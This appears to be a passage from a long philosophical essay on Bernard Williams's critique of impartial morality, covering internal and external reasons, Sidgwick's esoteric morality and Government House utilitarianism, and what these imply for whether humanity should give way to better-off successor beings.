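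Wolf's reading fits her wider view of morality. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that people who regard morality as overriding every other practical consideration lose the freedom to live lives they can find good and rewarding, and become less inclined to respect moral demands. Williams ends his essay similarly, saying that deep attachments always risk offending against the impartial view, but that without them a life would not have enough substance for a person to care about it or about impartial morality.

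A loving person may still want to know that her love is permissible. Love leads people to hide crimes and to give their relatives jobs that others deserved, and someone who knows this about herself has reason to ask where it might lead her. The stranger's family may also ask the husband why he saved his wife instead. He owes them an answer, and Fried's argument about chance might serve as one even if it makes a poor motive. The wife has moral views too. She may want him to save her without hesitation but be horrified if he would drown a child to do it, so she need not hope for a love that no moral consideration could restrain.

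Wolf could reply that if the answer might stop him, his love is conditional. But he can accept a limit on what he will do for his wife without loving her any less. Callcut alters the case so that the husband is the ship's captain and can save either his wife or a group of strangers stranded nearby. Fried had made an exception for officials, and Callcut agrees that the captain's duty is to rescue the group. But he denies that it is realistic, or attractive, to think of love as extending only as far as morality permits. The captain who leaves his wife to drown faces a real conflict between love and morality. Yet he may love her as much as any man who would have gone to her, and the conflict does not show that he should have gone. Wolf's reading is persuasive against a husband who treats permission as part of his reason for loving, but much less so against one who accepts that there are things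 he must not do, even for her.

J. David Velleman (1999) tries to remove the conflict by changing the account of love. He describes love as a response to another person's value as a rational being, in which one drops one's emotional defences. Everyone has that value, so love cannot be a reason for preferring one person to another. Velleman agrees that the man should save his wife, but for reasons that have "nothing essentially to do with love", such as their mutual commitments and dependencies. Callcut thinks this conclusion nearly refutes the theory, because a central reason for the man to save her is that he loves her, and he loves her partly for features and a shared history that other people do not have.

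### How far the case reaches

The rescue case concerns what should motivate a person within a relationship, and whether that motive needs permission from outside it. It doesn't show that the stranger matters less than the wife. If the stranger's husband were on deck instead, he should save the stranger for the same kind of reason. Williams can admit that the two deaths would be equally bad from the point of view of the universe without changing anything he says about the rescuer's motives.

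The case also has only one life on each side, so the utilitarian may have no preference between them and need not tell the man to do anything he would not do anyway. The mother at the pharmacy is in a harder position, because two toddlers need the medicine she wants for her son. To defend her, one would have to claim that her love can justify accepting the worse outcome, and Williams's remark about the husband does not establish that. It does suggest that if she is justified, her reason is that he is her son, not that the world goes better when parents think this way.

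### From a spouse to a species

Suppose a woman is asked why humanity should continue if other beings would live better lives in its place. She might answer that she wants humanity to continue because it is humanity, and feel that any further justification would be one thought too many. Whether Williams's phrase fits her case depends on how closely her attachment to humanity resembles the husband's attachment to his wife.

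Love of humanity may resemble love for a person in some ways. If Velleman were right about love, anyone who loved humanity for its members' rational nature would have the same ground for loving other rational beings, and could not object on that ground to their replacing us. If Callcut is right that people can love what is particular, they can love humanity for its own history, music and jokes. They don't have to admire it either. Velleman himself points out that people love cranky grandfathers and smothering parents whose company they can hardly bear.

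The argument from ground projects carries over more easily because it does not depend on humanity being like a spouse. The lexicographer is working for readers she will never meet. If many people's projects depend on later generations, asking them to welcome humanity's end means asking them to give up much of what they live for. Samuel Scheffler later built a fuller argument on such attachments. Such an argument would not cover everyone, though, since the lexicographer might be content with nonhuman readers.

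Love of humanity differs greatly from a husband's love for his wife. Williams appeals to what the wife might hope for, but humanity as a whole has no hopes. Individual people do hope to stay alive, but their claim not to be killed does not depend on anybody's love for the species. If people chose to let humanity die out over generations, there might be no one in the position of the drowning wife. The husband's love also picks out one person, whereas love of humanity would give him no reason to choose between his wife and a stranger, since both are human. In this respect it looks more like the general benevolence that Williams was contrasting with love.

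Large groups raise a further difficulty. If a man saved one of two drowning strangers because "he's Danish, like me", few people would say that asking whether this was permissible would be one thought too many, and they would wish he had asked. Sharing a nationality with millions of people is not a relationship with any of them, and sharing a species with billions may not be one either. A defender of humanity can answer that the Dane overlooks something more important that he shares with both strangers, which is that they are all human. But beings that replaced us might share our capacity to think and to suffer, and the defender would then have to explain why that is not more important still.

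The husband has only seconds to act, but people would have years to consider whether humanity should give way to something else, so the weaker reading of Williams's remark does not excuse them from asking whether their preference is justified. For that they would need Wolf's reading, which is more disputed. Whoever made such a decision would also be making it for everyone, which puts them closer to the ship's captain than to the husband. The captain must not favour his wife over the other passengers, but he owes his passengers more than he owes people on other ships, whether or not he loves any of them.

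## 1979 onwards: Whether reasons must connect with a person's own motives

Utilitarians who tell George to take the laboratory job and Kantians who tell the pianist to ruin his hands both assume that a person can have a reason that does not depend on anything he cares about. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams denied that anyone has reasons of that kind. If he was right, a person has a reason to promote the universal good only if doing so would serve some motive of his own, and not merely because it is good.

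### What deliberation can reach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) begins with two friends, Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant. Caroline mentions that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts, and both feel some inclination to go. Their inclination is imperfect evidence that the onion rings are a reason to go. But suppose Max hates onions and would rather stay at home. Does he still have a reason to go? On what Williams calls the internal reading, "Max has a reason to go" is true only if going would serve some motive of his, while on the external reading it could be true whatever his motives were.

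Williams calls all of a person's motives their subjective motivational set. It includes desires, but also personal loyalties, habits of emotional reaction, dispositions to value things, and projects the person is committed to. None of these has to be selfish. George's opposition to chemical weapons belongs to his set, and it gives him reasons just as his need for a salary does.

A motive that rests on a mistake gives a person no reason to act. Williams gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but Williams says he has none. If he drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief, which helps to explain what he did. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are missing a fact or are unaware of one of their own motives.

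A sound deliberative route is a course of reasoning, free of such errors, that leads from what a person already cares about to a motive for doing something. The simplest case is finding the means to an end. A person may also work out how to fit in two things she wants by doing one before the other, decide what would make for an entertaining evening, or judge which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. Williams includes imagination too, because picturing what something would be like can create a desire for it or remove one. The motivational set can therefore grow and shrink as a person deliberates, and Williams draws no fixed line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

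Williams returned to the subject several times. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) treats his 2001 wording as the one he preferred. It says that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from that person's motivational set to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this is only a necessary condition. Officially, Williams did not claim that every motive that survives deliberation gives a reason, though some of his other remarks suggest that he believed something close to it. A person can also have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to, so having a reason does not settle what to do.

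### Owen Wingrave's family

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do so, and they would mean this externally, in that they would not withdraw the claim on learning more about his motives.

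Williams argues against external reasons from the connection between reasons and explanation. If something is a reason for action, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help explain what they did. The Wingraves' supposed reason cannot by itself explain Owen's enlisting, because it was meant to hold even while he had no motive to enlist. He would have to come to believe in it. But if he came to believe that his family's tradition of military honour was a reason for him to enlist, he would care about that tradition, and would then have an internal reason.

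Someone who believes in external reasons has to explain how Owen could come to believe, in the right way, that he has a reason to enlist. Being swept along by his family's moving speeches would not be enough. He is supposed to acquire the motive because he is considering the matter correctly, which Williams takes to mean that rational deliberation would lead him to it whatever motives he started with. Yet deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen could reason from his present motives to enlisting, he already had an internal reason. If he could not, Williams sees no way for him to reach the new motive rationally.

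Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else. Often the speaker is just being optimistic about the person's motives. People who tell an uninterested patient that he has a reason to take his medicine may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. At other times they mean little more than that things would be better if he took it. Williams is willing to call people cruel, selfish or imprudent, but once a speaker has stopped appealing to their motives, he calls the suggestion that they are irrational "bluff". In a later essay on blame, he imagines telling a man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife, because she is his wife. The man answers that he does not care. Williams would call him many unpleasant things, but would not accuse him of overlooking a reason.

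The argument from explanation is weaker than it first looks. The fact that the bottle holds petrol is a reason for the man not to drink from it, but that fact cannot explain anything he does while he believes the bottle holds gin. So a reason need only be able to explain what a person would do after correcting his mistakes. A believer in external reasons can accept this and say that Owen or the callous husband is making a different kind of mistake. Whether Williams's argument succeeds therefore depends on what counts as deliberating well, which Christine Korsgaard and John McDowell both questioned.

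### Whether reason makes demands of its own

In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), Korsgaard, an American Kantian, distinguishes two doubts about pure practical reason, meaning reason that gives guidance without relying on any particular desire. Content scepticism is the doubt that pure reason can tell people what to do, and motivational scepticism is the doubt that it could move them to do it. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism always presupposes content scepticism, and that neither Hume nor Williams can therefore use motivation alone to show that morality has no foundation in pure reason.

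She agrees with Williams that reasons and motives are linked. But *Reason and practical regret* quotes her as requiring that claims about reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons", and actual people are not always rational. A man in a rage may fail to take an obvious step towards something he badly wants, yet nobody infers that he had no reason to take it. If reason did require everyone to give weight to other people's good, a man unmoved by their good would be failing in a comparable way. His indifference would be no evidence against the requirement, so one has to find out what reason requires before drawing conclusions from it.

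Williams had an answer to this, but it concedes a lot. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that a person who knows by pure reason that something is right thereby has a reason to do it, and Williams resisted this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he came to treat Kant's theory as a limiting case of internalism, not as a theory of external reasons. Kant thought correct deliberation would lead anyone to morality, whatever motives they started with, because the demands of morality are implicit in deliberating at all. Such reasons would apply to everyone and still connect with each person's motives. Williams thought Kant was wrong, but he needed separate arguments to show it.

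Defenders of Sidgwick can respond in the same way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer later defended the view that the impartial standpoint is the standpoint of a rational being. If they are right, everybody who deliberates well enough will find a reason to promote the universal good. Korsgaard's argument shows that Williams cannot rule this out just because many people feel no such motive, but utilitarians still have to show that reason has this content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Singer's earlier exhortations to take up the moral point of view as perhaps the most definite appeal to external reasons in contemporary moral philosophy, and as among the least clearly explained parts of his position.

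### McDowell on conversion

McDowell replied in 1995 that Williams had set the wrong test. He agreed that if Owen came to believe in a genuine external reason, he would have to be considering the matter correctly, but denied that he would have to get there by deliberating correctly. A man with a bad upbringing may have no motives from which argument could lead him to decent conduct. Something like a religious conversion might still bring him to see what decent people see, and he would then be seeing correctly without having reasoned his way there.

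Suppose a man hears Beethoven's late quartets as scraping. Nobody can argue him into liking them by appealing to his current tastes. Then he marries a cellist, and after ten years of rehearsals in the next room he hears them differently. He would probably say they had been worth listening to all along.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if moral insight is like seeing, then whatever a person comes to see adds to his internal reasons, as ordinary sight does. That is true of the man after his ten years, but McDowell's claim is about the years before. Williams's reply is better. He said that a sensible adult deciding what he has reason to do will consider how he falls short of an ideally wise person. A calm man might have good reason to stay and finish an argument with his brother, while a man who knows his own temper has reason to leave the room. We can't infer what a person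 has reason to do simply from what someone who saw everything correctly would do in his place.

McDowell also needs some way to tell a conversion that improves a person's vision from one that distorts it. People can lose attachments through conversion as well as gain them, and either way they usually feel afterwards that they see more clearly. He thinks people can judge such changes only from within some ethical outlook. If he is right, the possibility of conversion does not help anyone show, without presupposing an outlook, that the impartial one is correct.

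### Agony and future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's objection requires no theory of deliberation. He imagines a man who knows that he will be in agony next month unless he acts now, but who has no wish to avoid it, even after faultless deliberation. Williams must say that this man has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks this is plainly false, because what agony is like gives anyone a reason to avoid it, whether or not they want to.

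Parfit had earlier described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what happens on it as much as anyone would. Offered a choice between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday. He has no false beliefs about how much the operation will hurt or who will have it. Parfit considers this preference clearly irrational, although it contains no error of the sort that Williams's deliberation corrects.

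Internalists have generally replied that people with such motives are much stranger than they look. The man knows on Monday that by Tuesday morning he will bitterly regret his choice, so if he wants to avoid regret, or wants his plans to hold together, he can reason from those motives to choosing Wednesday. Parfit can stipulate that the man lacks those motives too. But Sharon Street argued in 2009 that if one fills in the details until the man is fully coherent, he becomes so unlike any human being that it is no longer obvious he is making a mistake. This reply weakens the example about Tuesdays more than the one about agony, because it is hard to believe that a man has no reason to avoid a month of agony, however odd he is.

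Parfit (2006) uses a story of Hare's to show where he thinks such views go wrong. A Swiss friend of Hare's had come to believe that nothing matters. Hare pointed out that to say something matters is to express somebody's concern, and that the friend was plainly concerned about several things. This persuaded the friend, but Parfit says that asking "whose concern?" may not help a person who doubts whether anything matters. Such a person may know what he is concerned about and want to know whether any of it is worth his concern.

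If Parfit is right about agony, there is at least one external reason and Williams's general thesis is false. It does not follow that the universal good gives everyone a reason. Sidgwick compared favouring oneself over others with favouring one moment of one's life over another, and Parfit's Tuesday case illustrates how arbitrary the second can be. But most people think that kinship or shared humanity is a better ground for special concern than a day of the week. Anyone who uses the Tuesday case against loyalty to humanity has to argue that being human is an equally arbitrary ground.

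### Reasons that do not mention the self

A more common complaint about internalism is that moral reasons do not feel as if they depend on anyone's motives. Queloz's example is the belief that every human being deserves equal consideration. Someone who holds this belief thinks that other people's claims give her reasons. It would be absurd for her to add the premise that she happens to have a suitable motive, which Queloz calls one thought too many.

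He defends Williams by placing the internal reasons thesis within what Williams called the ethnographic stance, in which an observer tries to make sense of how other people live without having to share their outlook. On his reading, the thesis is not a rule for people to apply when they deliberate. A person's motives can make something count as a reason for her without appearing in her thoughts, just as her eyes make her visual field possible without appearing in it. Williams said much the same in 2001. He held that the disposition in a person's motivational set just is a disposition to think "that is a reason for me", a thought that doesn't mention the set.

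This answers the charge that internalism makes people self-absorbed, and it leaves room for people who think in Sidgwick's way. A woman can see a stranger's pain as a reason to act without thinking about her own motives. An internalist claims only that she would have no such reason if nothing in her could respond to the pain. Parfit would still object, because his complaint was about the man who lacks that response, and Queloz's point does not address that case. Queloz does consider whether a person's convictions could survive if she came to believe that her reasons depend on her motives. He thinks some explanations of this kind weaken confidence, while others strengthen it.

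### A vote on humanity's end

*Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy* (Wilson 2016) treats Williams's denial of external reasons as central to his whole case against moral theory. The same denial yields an answer to a question about replacement. Suppose everyone alive has to vote on a plan to have no more children, so that other beings would take humanity's place over the next century. The plan would kill nobody, and the successors' world would be better than ours, judged impartially. Does a midwife who loves human beings have a reason to vote yes?

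On Williams's view, whether she has a reason to vote for the plan depends on what else she cares about. Suppose she has no false beliefs about the successors and has imagined their lives as fully as she can, but no sound reasoning leads from any of her motives to accepting the plan. Then she has no reason to vote for it, even if she agrees that their world would be better. Someone who insists that she still has a reason is telling her only that things would be better if the plan went ahead.

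These conditions are hard to satisfy. She may oppose the plan because she thinks the successors would feel nothing. If she is wrong, part of her opposition rests on a false belief, like the man's wish to drink from the bottle. If she has ever pitied an injured dog, she may have a motive that extends to beings unlike herself. Williams himself warned that people can seldom know that someone has no relevant motive at all.

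Supporters of the plan have to meet the same conditions. A man who votes yes because he believes the successors would be happy does not have that reason if they would be incapable of happiness, however certain he is. Another may like the plan in the abstract because he has never pictured the last primary school closing, and might stop liking it if he did.

Someone who believes in external reasons might tell the midwife that the better world gives her a reason whatever she feels. But external reasons do not have to be impartial. Parfit thought people often have sufficient reason to favour those close to them even when another act would make things go better impartially. One could extend this and hold that everyone has a reason to be loyal to humanity, even people who feel no loyalty to it.

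Williams cannot say that. Imagine a second voter, an accountant, who cares only about how much good the world contains. He can reason soundly, in a few steps, from that motive to voting yes, but he cannot reason from it to voting no. If the midwife tells him to stand by humanity because he is human, she is appealing to a loyalty he does not have, as the Wingraves did with Owen. She can call him cold. But Williams says that the trouble with an egoist is not characteristically irrationality, and by the same standard she cannot call the accountant irrational for refusing to side with his own kind. She may not even be able to blame him properly, since Williams held that blaming someone involves treating him as if he had a reason to do the right thing and did not do it.

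This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to find in Williams an argument for human survival that nobody could rationally reject. If the midwife has no reason to promote the universal good because it doesn't connect with her motives, then by the same reasoning the accountant has no reason to promote humanity's survival if it doesn't connect with his.

It does not leave the midwife defenceless, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bank robber who would achieve nothing he cares about by leaving banks alone. Other people can still demand that he stop, because *they* have reasons to want no bank robberies. Similarly, the midwife has every reason to outvote the accountant, whether or not he agrees. She also has a reason to bring up children who care about humanity. Williams says that people have reason to encourage certain dispositions in others partly because they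 have those dispositions themselves. But if a later generation grew up seeing humanity as a phase to get through, they would have correspondingly less reason to keep humanity going, and on Williams's view they need not be overlooking anything.

### People who hold both motives

Most people are unlike both voters. They would be sorry to see humanity end, and they also care, at least somewhat, about the good of beings they have no connection with. On Williams's view, such a person has a reason to vote each way. The general charge is that the universe's point of view gives human beings no reasons, but the internal reasons thesis supports this only for people like the midwife, whose motives the better world does not engage at all. A utilitarian can appeal to everyone else's existing concern for strangers, without relying on external reasons.

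He cannot assume that this concern must prevail. Someone with both motives will naturally first ask whether she can satisfy both, which Williams considers an ordinary part of deliberation. If the successors could live alongside humanity, she could have much of what she hopes for from them without voting for the plan. If they could not, she has to decide which concern matters more to her. Williams denies that this means measuring both in units of a single commodity.

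She may find that nothing settles the matter. In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley highlights Williams's idea that what a person would conclude by sound deliberation can be indeterminate, because she could soundly reach several conclusions, each weighing the considerations differently. Two people with the same mix of motives might then vote differently without either having reasoned badly. Sidgwick would have seen this as a failure of practical reason, like his own dualism. Williams thought we should expect some indeterminacy in practical reasoning, and that a good theory should preserve it.

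What other people tell her can also change what she has reason to do. Queloz describes a suggestion of Williams's, which Miranda Fricker developed, that a statement that someone has a reason may be false when it is made but help to become true. A man who wants the speaker's respect may come to care about what the speaker expects of him. Campaigning before the vote could work like this in either direction. A woman who keeps hearing people she admires call attachment to humanity parochial may gradually lose that attachment, and with it her reason to vote no, although nobody has given her an argument that the attachment was a mistake.

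## 1982 to 1985: Williams's case against Sidgwick's standpoint

If Williams was right about internal reasons, someone who cares nothing for the universal good has no reason to promote it. But Sidgwick cared about it a great deal, as other utilitarians do, so that argument does not apply to them. Williams addressed utilitarians like these in a 1982 lecture, "The Point of View of the Universe: Sidgwick and the Ambitions of Ethics", and again in a 1985 book. He asks what happens to people who take up the standpoint and must still live as friends, parents and colleagues.

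In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argues that utilitarians rely on two moral intuitions, though they often claim to set intuitions aside. One is Sidgwick's principle that a rational being should aim at good generally. The other is that no other ethical consideration is basic, so loyalty and honesty count only as far as they serve the general good. Sidgwick presented his principle as a requirement of reason. Williams thinks both are ethical claims, and that people who reject them, except egoists, are disagreeing about ethics.

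A utilitarian might defend the second principle by saying that simpler theories are better. Williams answers that the most economical explanation is not always the one with the fewest initial assumptions. Empiricists who supposed that the mind is empty before experience assumed little about it, but then needed elaborate and implausible accounts of how people learn. He also asks why simplicity should be a virtue in ethics at all. Sidgwick asked on what principles we are to systematize human activities, if not by taking universal happiness as their common end. Williams finds the question revealing because Sidgwick assumes that we should systematize them.

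### Guidance for the few

Critics had long accused utilitarians of wanting to replace natural affection with calculation. William Godwin had invited the charge by refusing to respect any consideration that an ordinary person would find compelling. Sidgwick defended special affections, and partiality in general, because they have good results. On this view, a utilitarian should welcome parental love even though parents do not love their children for the sake of the general happiness.

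It may also be better if most people never think about this justification. Suppose a solicitor has promised a dying client to spend the £6,000 in her desk on a headstone for her brother. She has no other family, the money would do far more good at a children's hospice, and nobody would ever find out. Clients would stop trusting solicitors if they announced that they broke such promises whenever they could do more good, but this solicitor does no such harm if he gives the money to the hospice and keeps quiet.

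Sidgwick accepted conclusions of this kind. On utilitarian principles, he wrote, it may be right to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Esoteric morality is moral guidance that is right to follow in secret but wrong to teach openly. Enlightened utilitarians might live by "refined and complicated" rules that could weaken other people's existing morality if introduced to them. Sidgwick expected most people to find this shocking and thought it best that they should. He added that utilitarians should keep the doctrine of secrecy itself fairly secret.

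### Government House

Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. It divides people into theorists, who understand the utilitarian point of everyone's virtues, and the rest, who only have the virtues. He thought the name was apt because utilitarianism had connections to colonial rule.

Williams objected partly to Sidgwick's elitism. He thought that Sidgwick had a deluded idea of what a utilitarian elite would be like, and that the outlook leaves no room for the value of a society whose members can see how it works. People who do not know the real grounds for the rules they live by cannot dispute those grounds. A utilitarian who accepted these criticisms might propose to educate everybody. But then everybody would know that honesty and loyalty matter only for their results, and Sidgwick wanted most people not to think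 this way because he expected the results to be worse. Without a class division to keep the theory from people whose conduct it might spoil, each person would have to keep it from herself.

Later utilitarians moved the division inside the individual. Hare, for instance, held that the same person should reflect as a utilitarian in a "cool hour" and rely on ordinary moral principles the rest of the time. This is more democratic, but Williams thinks this person would need a kind of deliberate forgetting to replace the class barriers on which Sidgwick relied. He gives Government House utilitarians some credit for realism because they at least said who the theorists were.

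In the 1982 lecture, Williams also accused Sidgwick of making "fairly uncritical use" of common-sense morality and of using utilitarianism to "justify the status quo". Skelton, in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, thinks this charge is overstated, because Sidgwick required people to give up so much for the victims of unforeseeable calamities. Skelton is right that this requirement goes well beyond endorsing what people already believed. But it makes Williams's other complaint harder to answer, because if the theorist must sometimes overrule people's ordinary attitudes, someone has to know when to do so, and it matters more who that person is.

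### Honesty from outside and from inside

A utilitarian looking at the solicitor from outside values his honesty only for its good effects. It leads him to keep promises, and people are better off when solicitors keep promises.

The solicitor does not see his honesty as a tool, and mostly he does not think about it at all. He thinks about the client's request and about the money, which is for the headstone. Williams points out that the utilitarian needs him to think this way, because a solicitor who regarded his honesty as a tool would start noticing occasions to be dishonest and would soon be less reliable than the utilitarian wants. Dispositions such as honesty also involve feeling and judgment, not only tendencies to act. Part of being honest is thinking that the truth matters apart from what one gains by telling it. So the utilitarian has to approve of the solicitor's believing something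 that is false by her own theory.

This causes no strain while she and the solicitor are different people. But suppose the solicitor agrees with Sidgwick and is alone in his office with the envelope. He thinks that the money is for the headstone, and he also thinks that he has this thought only because solicitors who have it generally do more good. Tonight he would do more good without that thought. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams says that such a person has nothing to fall back on except the thought that his disposition is a useful one to have. That does not answer the point that another act would have better results on this occasion.

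Smyth goes further in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*. He argues that someone who lets general consequences regulate a disposition of this kind has in a sense already lost it, much as George would have lost his commitment by entering it in the utilitarian sum. He uses an example from Edward Craig to show that the problem also arises for people who don't read moral philosophy. Some frightened people set up a sovereign to protect them from early and violent death. When a rebellion breaks out, he orders them to fight, which puts them at risk of just such a death. If they are loyal to him only because they want to stay safe, they will desert, and he will be unable to protect anyone. So they need a loyalty that goes beyond their reason for appointing him.

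Sidgwick may have underestimated the strain because of what he took ordinary morality to be. Krishna (2014), in *The Morality of Common Sense*, argues that Sidgwick treated it as a body of current opinion, which a philosopher can collect and make consistent. Krishna compares moral philosophy in this style to a road atlas, which is useful to motorists but leaves out the moors and woods. Such philosophy leaves out character, including people's habits and feelings. Although a person can suspend an opinion while she examines it, it is harder to see how she could suspend her love for her brother.

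### The hour away from life

Williams objects to the cool hour itself, not only to the discomfort of moving in and out of it. He thinks some indirect utilitarians imagine a person who leaves herself behind, looks at everything, including her own character, from the point of view of the universe, and then returns to practical life with the results. But she is still living her own life while she theorizes. Williams calls the separation of the theorist from the self she examines an "imposed and illusory dissociation". To judge whether loyalty is worth having, she must understand what betraying a friend amounts to, and she learned that by having friends. Williams doubts that anyone could understand human dispositions without assuming a more familiar picture of the world than the universe's point of view could supply.

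Smyth also argues that Sidgwick's principle, that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's, is consistent with nobody's good mattering at all. To become a utilitarian, a person has to add a claim, such as that suffering is bad. Someone who finds this claim evident when reflecting on cases is using one of her own values, not standing outside them.

That is a good reply to anyone who claims to judge from no standpoint at all, but it is weaker against a utilitarian who gives up that claim. She can say that she, like nearly everyone, believes suffering is bad, and then criticize any loyalty that causes needless suffering. To resist her, one must say that some loyalties have an authority of their own, and that denies the second of the two intuitions Williams began with.

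Williams suspects that the standpoint owes some of its prestige to science, because people may feel that they see the world as it really is only when they see it from outside. He thinks that scientists are right to aim at such a view, but that ethical thought aims to help people construct a world in which they can have a social, cultural and personal life. People who used only the concepts available from outside would have little more than the concepts of physics. This is an objection to utilitarians who think that the standpoint has authority because it is so detached. It mostly does not apply to Sidgwick, who counted pleasure and pain as the things that matter and wanted people to be impartial between the beings who feel them, which does not require thinking like a physicist.

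In an earlier chapter, directed at Kant, Williams contrasts deciding what to do with deciding what to believe. A person who asks what is true should not give evidence extra weight because it is hers. When she asks what to do, she may stand back from her desires, but she is still the person who has them and who will act. Standing back does not turn her into someone whose fundamental interest is the harmony of all interests. Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, objects that a person who stands back from her perceptions is also still the person who has them, yet she can assess them impartially. Williams had said that reflection about belief is impartial because it seeks truth, not because it is reflection. This answers Seabright only if practical reasoning does not also aim at something that is the same for everyone. Sidgwick thought it did, so Williams cannot just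 assume that it does not.

### The reflection Williams allows

Williams's objection does not rule out examining one's own practices. Thomas Nagel, also writing in the London Review of Books, described him as the foremost representative of the view that philosophical reflection of the highest order need not go beyond the contingent features of human life.

Williams himself talks of seeing dispositions from outside, and Smyth offers an account of what he could mean. On this account, a person imagines someone who lacks one of her dispositions but shares some of her other values, and tries to justify the disposition to them. The solicitor might imagine a colleague who thinks headstones are a waste of money but cares whether the old and ill can trust their lawyers. The solicitor leaves the commitment he is defending out of the argument and relies on others. Williams uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's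 image of sailors who repair their ship at sea and can never take the whole of it apart at once.

Williams thinks that reflection of this kind can be sharply critical. For example, an employer who says openly that he wants someone intelligent, reliable and male is not being inconsistent, but his openness makes him no less unjust. He may be irrational in another way, because being male has nothing to do with the job, or because he has persuaded himself of a convenient story about the women who apply. One can show this by getting him to look at what he is doing, without appealing to a general theory of ethics.

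Many people treat the difference between an early fetus and a newborn baby as a reason when they think about killing. A theorist may ask what justifies them in doing so, and can then ask the same about any answer they give. Williams replies that the questions must eventually reach a practice for which nobody can give a further reason. If it is acceptable to end with one such practice, he sees no obvious objection to ending with several.

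Seabright points out that being unable to question all our beliefs at once doesn't mean we should question fewer of them than we do. Sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea might still rebuild most of it in a month. Williams therefore needs a separate reason for caution, and he argues that modern people have too few ethical ideas and should cherish those they have. A utilitarian will answer that some of those ideas protect the people who hold them at the expense of outsiders. Williams agrees that traditional distinctions are open to criticism. He denies only that someone could step outside every practice, judge them all from nobody's point of view, and thereby gain authority over how people live. He writes that "the only serious enterprise is living" and that we have to live during the reflection as well as after it.

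### A public defence of secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick on esoteric morality in 2014. They reject the condition, held by many philosophers, that a moral rule is acceptable only if people can advocate it publicly. In an application Schultz quotes, they argue that if asking people to give a great deal to the poor leads them to give less than a modest request would, a utilitarian should publicly recommend the modest amount and praise those who give it. They admit that they arguably should not have written the chapter, but say that leaving the subject out of a book on Sidgwick might have led readers to conclude that he had no defence, which could also have had bad consequences.

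Smyth does not believe this explanation. He says an esoteric utilitarian should be pleased if most people find utilitarianism indefensible, and concludes that the two philosophers published because they love philosophy but could not admit it. This is partly unfair, because the two philosophers defend keeping some acts and some advice secret, which does not require hiding the whole theory. A weak argument is also poor evidence of the motives of the people who gave it. But if Smyth is right about them, then like the solicitor they can honour their commitment only by not asking too closely what it achieves.

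Their example about giving is also easier to defend than Sidgwick's doctrine. A charity can say openly that it asks for 5 per cent of people's income because hardly anyone would give 30, and donors who know this may still give the 5 per cent. The solicitor cannot announce his policy, because his clients would leave. A utilitarian can accept this and still say that he should secretly give the money to the hospice. But she has a utilitarian reason to hesitate, because a man who acts in secret is the only judge of whether his case is an exception, and nobody can correct him if he is wrong.

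This matters more when the decision is larger. Suppose a few people could decide whether humanity continues. They conclude that other beings would live better lives in its place, and they expect everyone else to resist if told. Any sensible utilitarian would give heavy weight to the risk of panic and the risk that these people are wrong. But on Sidgwick's principles, everyone else's claim to be told would depend entirely on the results of telling them.

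### Promises at five in the morning

The solicitor example may make the two views of honesty look harder to combine than they usually are. A woman who has promised to drive her neighbour to the airport at five in the morning can explain why people need the practice of promising, and the explanation does not tempt her to break her promise. Smyth notes that people mix the two kinds of thought all the time. When they ask the ordinary moral question "What if everyone did that?", they justify a commitment by appeal to something other than the commitment itself. If Williams meant that nobody can steadily regard a habit as both useful and important in itself, he was wrong.

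But the woman also thinks that her neighbour has a claim on her, apart from the usefulness of promises. If she learns at half past four that he could easily get a taxi, she still thinks so, and that may get her out of bed. A utilitarian in her place believes that the neighbour's claim amounts to nothing more than the usefulness of the practice. The utilitarian can remind herself that people who want to go back to sleep are bad judges of whether a promise matters, and on most mornings this will be enough to get her up. The same reminder does not help the solicitor, who has checked his reasoning carefully and may well be right about the hospice.

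So the instability comes from believing that only usefulness justifies the habit. Williams has shown that the solicitor cannot wholeheartedly regard the money as the client's to direct while also regarding it as his own to use for the best. Even so, this does not show that he should buy the headstone. A utilitarian may think the conflict worth accepting, and Peter Railton and Hare both argued that it is less serious than Williams supposed.

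Smyth also argues that the objection applies to Williams himself, who says near the end of the 1985 book that ethical thought "has no chance of being everything it seems". On Williams's view, even a foundation in human well-being would justify only a disposition to accept certain ethical statements, and would not directly show that they are true. Honest or loyal people do not see their ethical beliefs that way. Smyth says that if everyone who reflects must live with a gap between how ethics seems and what justifies it, Williams can hardly blame utilitarians for producing one, and Hare's division of moral thinking may simply describe how reflective people live. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams tried to do better by showing how truthfulness is connected to other things people value, such as science and freedom from tyranny. Smyth replies that this too supports the disposition indirectly.

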